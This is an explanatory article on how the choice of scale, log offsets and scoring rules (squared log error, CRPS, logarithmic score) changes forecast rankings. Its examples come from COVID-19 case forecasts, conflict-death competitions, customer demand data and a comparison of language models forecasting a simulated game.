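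A forecaster who trains on squared log error to guard against underestimating an epidemic will therefore get forecasts below the mean, and their sum will usually fall short of the total number of cases. Quantile loss at a level above one half would guard against underestimation directly. The scikit-learn guide advises users to choose the quantity they want to forecast first, then a score that is strictly consistent for it. Its list of quantities and matching scores, which it describes as incomplete, does not include squared log error. That score would match the geometric mean, or exp(E[log(y + 1)]) − 1 in the library's version, which adds 1 before taking logs.

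### Reasons to score in logs

Many users think about errors in percentages. Bosse and colleagues show that the absolute error in logs is close to the absolute percentage error when the forecast is close to the outcome. For example, a forecast 10% too high has a log error of 0.095.

For larger errors, logs avoid the percentage error's bias toward low forecasts. A forecast of half the outcome has a percentage error of 50% and a forecast of twice the outcome has one of 100%, while both have a log error of 0.69. The percentage error of a positive forecast can't exceed 100% when the forecast is too low, but it has no limit when the forecast is too high. By Gneiting's results on scores weighted by the outcome, the best forecast of the lognormal target with mean 100 is 33.3 under absolute percentage error and 23.1 under squared percentage error, compared with 69.3 under squared or absolute error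 in logs.

Bosse and colleagues also relate log errors to growth rates, which are often what epidemic forecasters are trying to estimate. If cases start at y₀ and grow at an average rate r for a time t, they reach y₀exp(rt). If the forecaster expects a rate r̂ instead, the absolute error in logs is

|log(y₀ exp(r̂t)) − log(y₀ exp(rt))| = t|r̂ − r|.

Suppose a country has 100 cases a week and cases grow exponentially at a rate of 0.2 a week, reaching 223 after four weeks. A forecaster who expects a rate of 0.1 forecasts 149 cases, and one who expects 0.3 forecasts 332. Both are equally wrong about the growth rate and have a log error of 0.4, but the low forecast misses by 73 cases and the high one by 109. Absolute error on the original scale therefore favours forecasters who underestimate growth.

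The target in the first conflict competition, the change in log(deaths + 1), works the same way. The forecast change and the actual change are both measured from the last known month, so that month's deaths cancel out. The squared error of the change therefore equals the squared log error of the number of deaths, with an offset of 1.

A third argument for scoring in logs is that, on the original scale, the largest series dominate an average over many series. In logs, the best possible forecast of an exponentially distributed target has an expected squared error of 1.64 whether the mean is 100 or 10,000. According to *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020), the organisers of this contest to predict energy meter readings used the root mean squared log error to reduce the risk that meters with very high consumption would unfairly influence the score. They could not design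 their own score because the contest ran on non-profit terms.

Whether large series should count for more depends on what the forecasts are for. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge the view that errors in places with many cases should weigh more, because forecasts matter most for public health there. They reply that health officials may care especially about the moment when cases start to rise from a low level. Scoring on the original scale penalizes a forecaster very little for missing that moment.

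### What a log score undervalues

Scoring in logs gives small values more weight and large values less. If a shop forecasts 500 units for Black Friday and demand is 1,000, the squared log error is 0.48, the same as when it forecasts 5 units for a quiet Tuesday and demand is 10. If the shop loses the same profit on each unit it is short, the Black Friday miss is a hundred times as expensive.

Under squared log error, the best forecast almost ignores rare disasters. In the example from Hegre and colleagues, one country has a 1% chance of 120 deaths and another has a 60% chance of two deaths, so both have a mean of 1.2. With an offset of 1, the best forecast is 0.05 deaths for the first country and 0.93 for the second. Forecasting 1.2 for the first country raises the expected error from 0.23 to 0.78, because the forecast is slightly too high in the 99% of months without deaths.

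Random variation near zero has a large effect on scores in logs. With an offset of 1, forecasting one sale on a day with none gives a squared log error of 0.48, about the same as forecasting 50 on a day with 100 sales. With an offset of 0.01, the error for the first forecast rises to 21.3. Small and large series get equal weight only when their spread is proportional to their level. Small counts don't meet this condition, so slow sellers can dominate the average.

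This noise is the same for every forecaster who predicts the same outcomes, so it doesn't change which of them has the lowest expected score. But a scorer needs more data to tell two forecasters apart. Bosse and colleagues note another problem, which affects forecasts given as ranges. A range from zero to ten cases is narrow in cases but very wide in logs. Where this happens, they suggest adding 10 instead of 1 before taking logs.

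A log score is also hard to translate into practical consequences. A mean absolute error of 70 units can be multiplied by the profit lost on each unit, but a squared log error of 1.64 can't be converted directly into money or lives. The closest option is to take the square root and exponentiate. For the exponential target, this gives a typical error of a factor of 3.6, but it doesn't show whether that factor applies to ten units or ten thousand.

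An offset also makes the score depend on the unit of measurement, just as it does a fitted model. Suppose a meter records 1 kilowatt-hour and the forecast was 0.5. With an offset of 1, the squared log error is 0.08 if both values are in kilowatt-hours and 0.48 if they are in watt-hours.

### Distributions, and logs taken after scoring

With point forecasts, a scorer who changes from original units to logs changes the number that forecasters should report. This problem disappears when they report whole distributions. A score for distributions is proper if a forecaster has the lowest expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in. A common one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which generalises the absolute error. If F(t) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most t, then

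CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt,

where 1{t ≥ y} is 1 when t is at least y and 0 otherwise. If the forecast puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS is the absolute error of that number.

Scoring in logs replaces the outcome y with log y and the forecast distribution F with the corresponding distribution of log y. Bosse and colleagues point out that the score stays proper, because this amounts to changing the target. Someone who reports the true distribution of y has also reported the true distribution of log y. This doesn't hold for a forecast of the mean alone, since the log of the mean is not the mean of the logs. Scorers who collect distributions can therefore use both scales, as Bosse and colleagues recommend, without penalising an honest forecaster on either. The choice of scale can still change the ranking of imperfect forecasters, as it did when they compared forecasts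 of COVID-19 cases and deaths.

The scorer must take logs of the forecasts and outcomes before calculating the score. Bosse and colleagues tested what happens when a scorer instead calculates the CRPS in original units, takes the log of each day's score and then averages. They used outcomes from a lognormal distribution whose logs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The forecasts were also lognormal, with the correct log mean and log standard deviations between 0.1 and 2. On average, the CRPS in original units and the CRPS of the logged values were both lowest when the forecast used the true standard deviation of 1. The average log of the CRPS was lowest at 0.9, so forecasters could improve their expected score by claiming to be more certain than they were.

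Averaging the logs of daily scores gives bad days less weight. Scores of 1 and 100 have the same average log as two scores of 10, though their ordinary average is 50.5 rather than 10. Averaging logs therefore favours overconfident forecasts, which score very well when the outcome lands near their centre and badly when it doesn't. Taking the log of the final average is harmless because it doesn't change the forecasters' ranking.

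With one well-known score, the scale doesn't matter at all. The logarithmic score is −log f(y), where f(y) is the density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. When the target changes from y to z = log y, the density becomes y f(y), so the score becomes

−log(y f(y)) = −log f(y) − log y.

The extra term depends only on the outcome, so it is the same for every forecaster. For example, suppose one forecaster reports an exponential distribution with mean 100, another reports one with mean 50, and the outcome is 100. Their scores are 5.61 and 5.91 in original units and 1.00 and 1.31 in logs, a difference of 0.31 on both scales. For counts, where forecasters report probabilities instead of densities, each forecaster's score is the same on both scales.

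The logarithmic score also has drawbacks, which is why the COVID-19 forecasting projects used an approximation of the CRPS instead. The logarithmic score is hard to apply to forecasts given as a few quantiles or a set of simulated values. It also heavily penalizes a forecaster when an outcome they thought nearly impossible occurs. If the outcome is 2,000, the exponential distribution with mean 100 scores 24.6, while the Pareto with the same mean and median scores 14.2. One such day can outweigh a month of slightly better forecasts, so with spiky targets the ranking may depend mainly on who described the tail correctly.

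## How the scale of scoring changes which forecaster wins

Even when forecasters report whole distributions, the choice of scale changes how much each kind of mistake affects the score. Bosse and colleagues measured this effect using forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases and deaths that research teams submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub between March 2021 and December 2022.

Bosse and colleagues used the seven models that had forecast both targets in 32 European locations on at least 46 dates. The forecasts covered 92 weeks and were made one to four weeks ahead. Each consisted of 23 quantiles, from the 1st to the 99th percentile. The team scored them with the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS by doubling the quantile loss and averaging it over the 23 quantiles. For the log scale, they added 1 to every quantile and outcome and took logs before scoring.

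| | Original scale: mean | Original scale: standard deviation | Log scale: mean | Log scale: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly cases | 61,979 | 171,916 | 9.19 | 2.10 |
| Weekly deaths | 220 | 435 | 3.89 | 1.96 |
| Scores for case forecasts | 15,840 | 53,117 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Scores for death forecasts | 31 | 65 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

On the original scale, the average score for cases is about 500 times the average for deaths, so an average over both targets would reflect almost only cases. In logs, the two averages are similar. The standard deviation of the case scores is 3.4 times their mean on the original scale, so a few weeks in large countries dominate the average. In logs, it is about equal to the mean. A single-number forecast that misses by a factor of 1.3 scores 0.27 in logs.

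### How scores grow with the size of the forecast

Even a forecaster who knows the true distribution gets a positive score, because the outcome still varies. If the distribution is roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the expected CRPS is about σ/√π, or 0.56σ. Scores therefore grow with the spread, which is why Bosse and colleagues could use them in the regression that favoured logs over the square root:

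log(score) = α + β log(median forecast).

The slope β ranged from 0.83 to 0.89 across both targets and all four horizons. A slope of 1 would suit the log transform exactly, and 0.5 would suit the square root. For forecasts of cases two weeks ahead, β was 0.88, and a forecast ten times as large had a score 7.5 times as high.

Bosse and colleagues then fitted similar lines to the scores on the other two scales. The three fitted lines for cases two weeks ahead give these typical scores:

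| Scale | Median forecast of 10 cases | Median forecast of 100,000 cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.9 | 19,000 | 3,200 |
| Square root | 1.5 | 52 | 35 |
| Log, offset of 1 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

Logs come closest to treating the two forecasts equally, but they give the small one about twice the weight.

### Why average rankings change more than single ones

For a single target, such as deaths in one country in one week, the seven models mostly ranked in the same order on both scales, though less so at longer horizons. When scores were averaged over many weeks and places, the models' relative positions differed considerably between the two scales.

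Suppose one country has 100,000 cases and another has 100. Forecaster A predicts 110,000 and 200, and forecaster B predicts 120,000 and 110.

| | Large country | Small country | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, absolute error | 10,000 | 100 | 5,050 |
| B, absolute error | 20,000 | 10 | 10,005 |
| A, absolute error in logs | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| B, absolute error in logs | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Forecaster A is better in the large country and B is better in the small one on either scale, but the scale changes which has the better average score. A wins on the original scale because the large country dominates the average, whereas B wins in logs because A's worst relative error is in the small country.

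The same reweighting happens over time. In Germany in May 2022, forecasts that still pointed upwards after cases had begun to fall added a lot to the scores on the original scale. They mattered less in logs because the errors were small relative to the high number of cases. In July 2021, the forecasts missed the start of a rise from low numbers, which added little to the scores on the original scale but much more in logs.

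For cases, two models changed rank the most when forecasts were scored on the log scale. ILM-EKF did better because it often overshot, and the log scale reduced the penalty for overshooting. The Hub's simple baseline model did worse because it often gave a substantial probability to zero cases, which makes a forecast very wide on the log scale. The Hub's ensemble, which combines the submitted forecasts, ranked first on both scales. The choice of scale therefore mattered to anyone picking a single model, but not to health officials who followed the organisers' advice to use the ensemble.

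Bosse and colleagues compared the models by relative skill. For each pair of models, they divided one model's average score by the other's, using only the forecasts both had made, and then took the geometric mean of each model's ratios. This allows for missing forecasts, but large countries can still dominate the averages in each ratio.

### How the offset moves weight between places

The offset also affects how much each place counts. Suppose a small country has 3 deaths when the forecast was 1, and a large country has 1,000 when the forecast was 800. The table shows the absolute error in log(deaths + a) for different offsets a.

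| Offset a | Small country | Large country | Small ÷ large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.10 | 0.22 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 530 | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| No logs | 2 | 200 | 0.01 |

With an offset of 0.001, the smallest of the 32 locations had the largest average scores for both cases and deaths. Bosse and colleagues also tried offsets of ten times the median outcome (530 for deaths and 101,630 for cases). With these, the pattern across locations closely resembled the pattern without logs. They recommend plotting each location's average score under several offsets and choosing the offset that weights locations according to the user's priorities. The forecaster or organiser should choose it before seeing which model scores best under it.

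### What the exclusions mean for outliers

Bosse and colleagues removed observations that the Hub had marked as anomalies, along with any remaining negative counts. This excluded an average of 12.1 of the 92 weeks per location for cases (13.2%) and 12.4 for deaths (13.5%). They also removed fewer than 0.2% of each model's forecasts, which disagreed extremely with the outcomes, because these had an excessive influence on average scores and they wanted to show how logs affect normal forecasts. They say that a regular evaluation should usually keep such errors.

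After the exclusions, a model has up to about 2,500 forecasts at each horizon. By a rough calculation, if one of them predicts 10 million cases and the outcome is 10,000, it adds about 4,000 to the average absolute error, or a quarter of the average case score of 15,840. On the log scale, it adds 0.003, or 1% of the average score of 0.27. Six such forecasts, under 0.25% of the total, would more than double the score on the original scale.

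The study therefore shows how logs shift weight among ordinary weeks and places, but not how they affect the extreme errors that are often the reason for using them. Including the forecasts with extreme errors would probably have made the two rankings differ more. Removing them also helps models that occasionally fail badly, because forecasts were removed for large misses.

### Conflict deaths, from logs to counts

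The organisers of the conflict forecasting competitions switched from log(deaths + 1) to raw counts. In the 2023/24 challenge, 13 teams submitted 24 models. Teams could supply 15 to 1,000 simulated death counts for each month and each country or grid cell, and the main score was the CRPS of these counts. Hegre and colleagues give two reasons for the change. Adding 1 is arbitrary, and the choice matters because most outcomes are zero. They also believe that raw counts usefully reward models that raise their forecasts above zero.

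The second reason is strong for point forecasts, because scoring in logs pulls the best forecast towards zero, but it is weaker for distributions. In the earlier example, a country has a 1% chance of 120 deaths and otherwise has none. A forecast that gives zero deaths a probability of 100% has an expected CRPS of 1.200, and the true distribution has 1.188. In log(deaths + 1), the two scores are 0.0480 and 0.0475. The true distribution scores 1% better on either scale, because with only two possible outcomes a change of scale multiplies every forecaster's CRPS by the same factor.

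The scale does change how much each country counts in the average. A country with a 1% chance of 2 deaths counts for one-sixtieth as much as that country when scoring raw counts, and about a quarter as much when scoring logs. The main argument for raw counts is therefore that larger wars should count for more, which is reasonable for an early-warning system.

The organisers published scores for several simple country-level benchmarks. One always forecasts zero. Another repeats the last known monthly count, from October of the previous year, with Poisson variation around it. A third treats the last 12 known monthly counts as equally likely outcomes. The table shows their average CRPS.

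| Benchmark | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 24.1 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 87.3 | 121.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Last known count | 20.2 | 9.5 | 23.7 | 85.6 | 131.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| Last 12 known counts | 14.5 | 9.2 | 21.3 | 76.9 | 124.0 | 50.4 | 49.4 |

Repeating the last known count scored better than always forecasting zero in four of the six years, but its overall score is nearly three times as bad because of 2023. The CRPS of an all-zero forecast equals the number of deaths, so its 2023 score of 53.5 is the average number of deaths per country per month. The last-count forecasts missed by an average of 679 that year, so they must have averaged at least 625.

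Hegre and colleagues also computed an ignorance score, the logarithmic score applied to bins of 0 deaths, 1–2, 3–5 and so on, up to a bin for more than 1,000. In every year, repeating the last known count beat always forecasting zero on this score. The bins widen as the counts rise, so they work like a coarse log scale. When the outcome exceeds 1,000, forecasts of 2,000 and 200,000 deaths score the same. The organisers acknowledge that the binned score is no longer proper, so a forecaster could gain a little by shifting probability between bins.

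### Years that a few events decide

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the challenge's grid-cell track, which covers Africa and the Middle East. Its tree-based models first estimate the probability of any deaths in a cell, then a distribution for the number of deaths. The entry ranked first on this track in the organisers' evaluation of forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025.

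Across the test years 2018 to 2023, the average CRPS of Mittermaier and colleagues' main model had a correlation of 0.99998 with the total number of deaths. The correlation is exactly 1 by construction for the all-zero forecast. It is −0.11 for the benchmark that repeats the last known count, because that benchmark forecast far too many deaths in 2023. The main model's correlation is nearly perfect because its forecasts are close to zero almost everywhere. A year's score therefore mostly measures how many people died, and Mittermaier and colleagues warn against comparing scores between years.

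| Year | CRPS, always zero | CRPS, tree-based model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.144 | 0.130 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.115 | 0.101 | 12% |
| 2020 | 0.132 | 0.118 | 11% |
| 2021 | 0.940 | 0.925 | 1.6% |
| 2022 | 1.138 | 1.127 | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 0.224 | 0.215 | 4.0% |

The model improves on the all-zero forecast by 0.009 to 0.015 every year, but in 2021 and 2022 this gain is tiny compared with the error from deaths that both forecasts missed.

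The published errors imply that one grid cell had at least 87,000 recorded deaths in a single month of 2021, which is at least 59% of the year's total. For an all-zero forecast, the mean absolute error is the average count, 0.940, and the mean squared error is the average squared count, 81,845. The sum of squared counts can't exceed the largest count times the sum of the counts, so the largest count must be at least 81,845/0.940, or about 87,000. All eight forecasts in the comparison have mean squared errors between 81,843 and 81,845, so squared error can't distinguish between them.

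In the training data, the median count in cells with any deaths is 5. An all-zero forecast's error for the cell with 87,000 deaths is about 17,000 times its error for a cell with 5. In log(deaths + 1), it would be only about six times as large. A log score would therefore distinguish better between forecasters in ordinary conflicts, but it would give the deadliest month in the data only about as much weight as six small clashes.

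Mittermaier and colleagues also tried to separate the models by simulating forecasts of varying quality. Misplacing a further 10% of the violent cells raised the average CRPS by 0.018 to 0.027, depending on the year. Their best models beat the best benchmark by an average of 0.007, which they consider a real improvement. They drew the simulated death counts from observed values below 1,000, so we can learn little from the experiment about 2021 and 2022.

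In the other, they ranked six forecasts within each country, so that no war could dominate. Their model came fifth by average rank, because it always gives violence a small probability and so narrowly loses to the all-zero forecast in peaceful countries. When they counted only countries and years with violence, it came first. That comparison favours any forecaster who exaggerates risk, because it leaves out the peaceful cases, where false alarms would worsen the score.

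### Other evaluation choices that change the winner

Two studies from 2026 show that other choices of evaluation can also reverse a ranking. Neither of them scores forecasts in logs.

Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, studied the monthly value of work that 1,887 business customers bought on a marketplace for technical services. Their company's existing method takes the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent momentum. It ranked second of 19 methods for the market total, where none was significantly better, but 23rd of 25 for individual customers, where 19 were significantly better. When they compared the same 19 methods over the same periods, it still fell from second for the total to 17th for individual customers.

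The customer-level ranking uses the root mean squared scaled error, which divides each customer's errors by those of a simple seasonal forecast for the same customer. Like a log score, this keeps large customers from dominating the average. Weighting customers by their monthly volume moved the company's method only from 23rd to 20th, so equal weighting doesn't explain its fall. Adding customers together smooths out their individual swings. In a typical month, the total moves by 7% of its average, while the median customer moves by 32%. Changing the scale of scoring doesn't remove the need to score forecasts at the level where people will use them.

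Scoring prediction intervals instead of point forecasts also reordered the methods. Islam and Mohammed used the same procedure to build each method's intervals from its own past errors. The rank correlation between point accuracy and interval quality was 0.39 over all customers and 0.02 for those who bought only occasionally. On public Walmart sales data the correlation was 0.89, so the reordering may not generalise.

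*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on two kinds of forecast about a simulated strategy game. In the first, models gave the probability that a quantity, such as a civilisation's treasury, would pass a threshold. The paper scored these forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (0 or 1). In the second, models gave five percentiles of the quantity itself, which the paper scored with the CRPS.

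More capable models did better on the threshold questions, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between capability and accuracy, but worse on the CRPS at the longest horizon, with a correlation of −0.42. The form of the question doesn't explain the difference, because it remained when Merrill and colleagues derived threshold probabilities from the models' own percentiles for the four quantities most prone to decline. The correlations were then 0.50 for the Brier score and −0.51 for the CRPS. A similar reversal appeared in measles outbreaks in US states from 1928 to 1962.

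The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all possible thresholds, so it depends on how far a forecast's upper tail extends. Suppose the outcome is 100. Model A gave a probability of 80% to 100 and 20% to 200, while model B gave 90% to 100 and 10% to 10,000.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, threshold of 150 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CRPS, original scale | 4 | 99 |
| CRPS, log scale | 0.028 | 0.046 |

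Model B wins on the threshold score and loses on both versions of the CRPS, but its CRPS is 1.7 times as bad in logs, compared with 25 times on the original scale. Like B, more capable models raised their 90th percentile to follow a growing series and were penalized heavily when the growth stopped. The reversal didn't appear when simulated series grew linearly before a crash.

Exponential growth is also the setting in which Bosse and colleagues argue for logs, so it would be useful to know whether the reversal holds under log scoring. Merrill and colleagues' results don't show this, because they took logs only of CRPS values they had already computed, in a significance test on four versions of one model, Llama 3.1.

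### What a report of results should state

A report of forecasting results should name the quantity that forecasters gave, such as the mean, the median or a set of quantiles. If they gave only point forecasts, the report needs a separate forecast for each score.

The report should also give the scale and, for logs, confirm that the scorer took them before calculating the score. It should state the offset's unit and time period, since adding 1 to daily deaths gives a different score from adding 1 to weekly deaths. If errors are scaled by those of a reference forecast, every method needs the same divisor. Islam and Mohammed first divided the errors of their company's method-selection rule by a smaller number than they used for the other methods. The rule appeared worse than doing nothing, but after they corrected the mistake, it cut the error by 23.5%.

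When forecasts are distributions, reporting scores on both the original and log scales takes little extra work. If one forecaster wins on both, as the COVID-19 ensemble did, readers don't need to decide which scale is right. If the winners differ, breaking the scores down by the size of the target shows where each forecaster does better. Bosse and colleagues also suggest combining scores from several scales with explicit weights, so that users can state how much they care about each kind of error.

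Two further figures help readers judge forecasts of spiky data. One is the score of a trivial benchmark for the same period, such as always forecasting zero. Without it, readers can mistake a violent year for a year of bad forecasting. The other is the number of observations and forecasts the evaluators removed, along with the rankings before and after.
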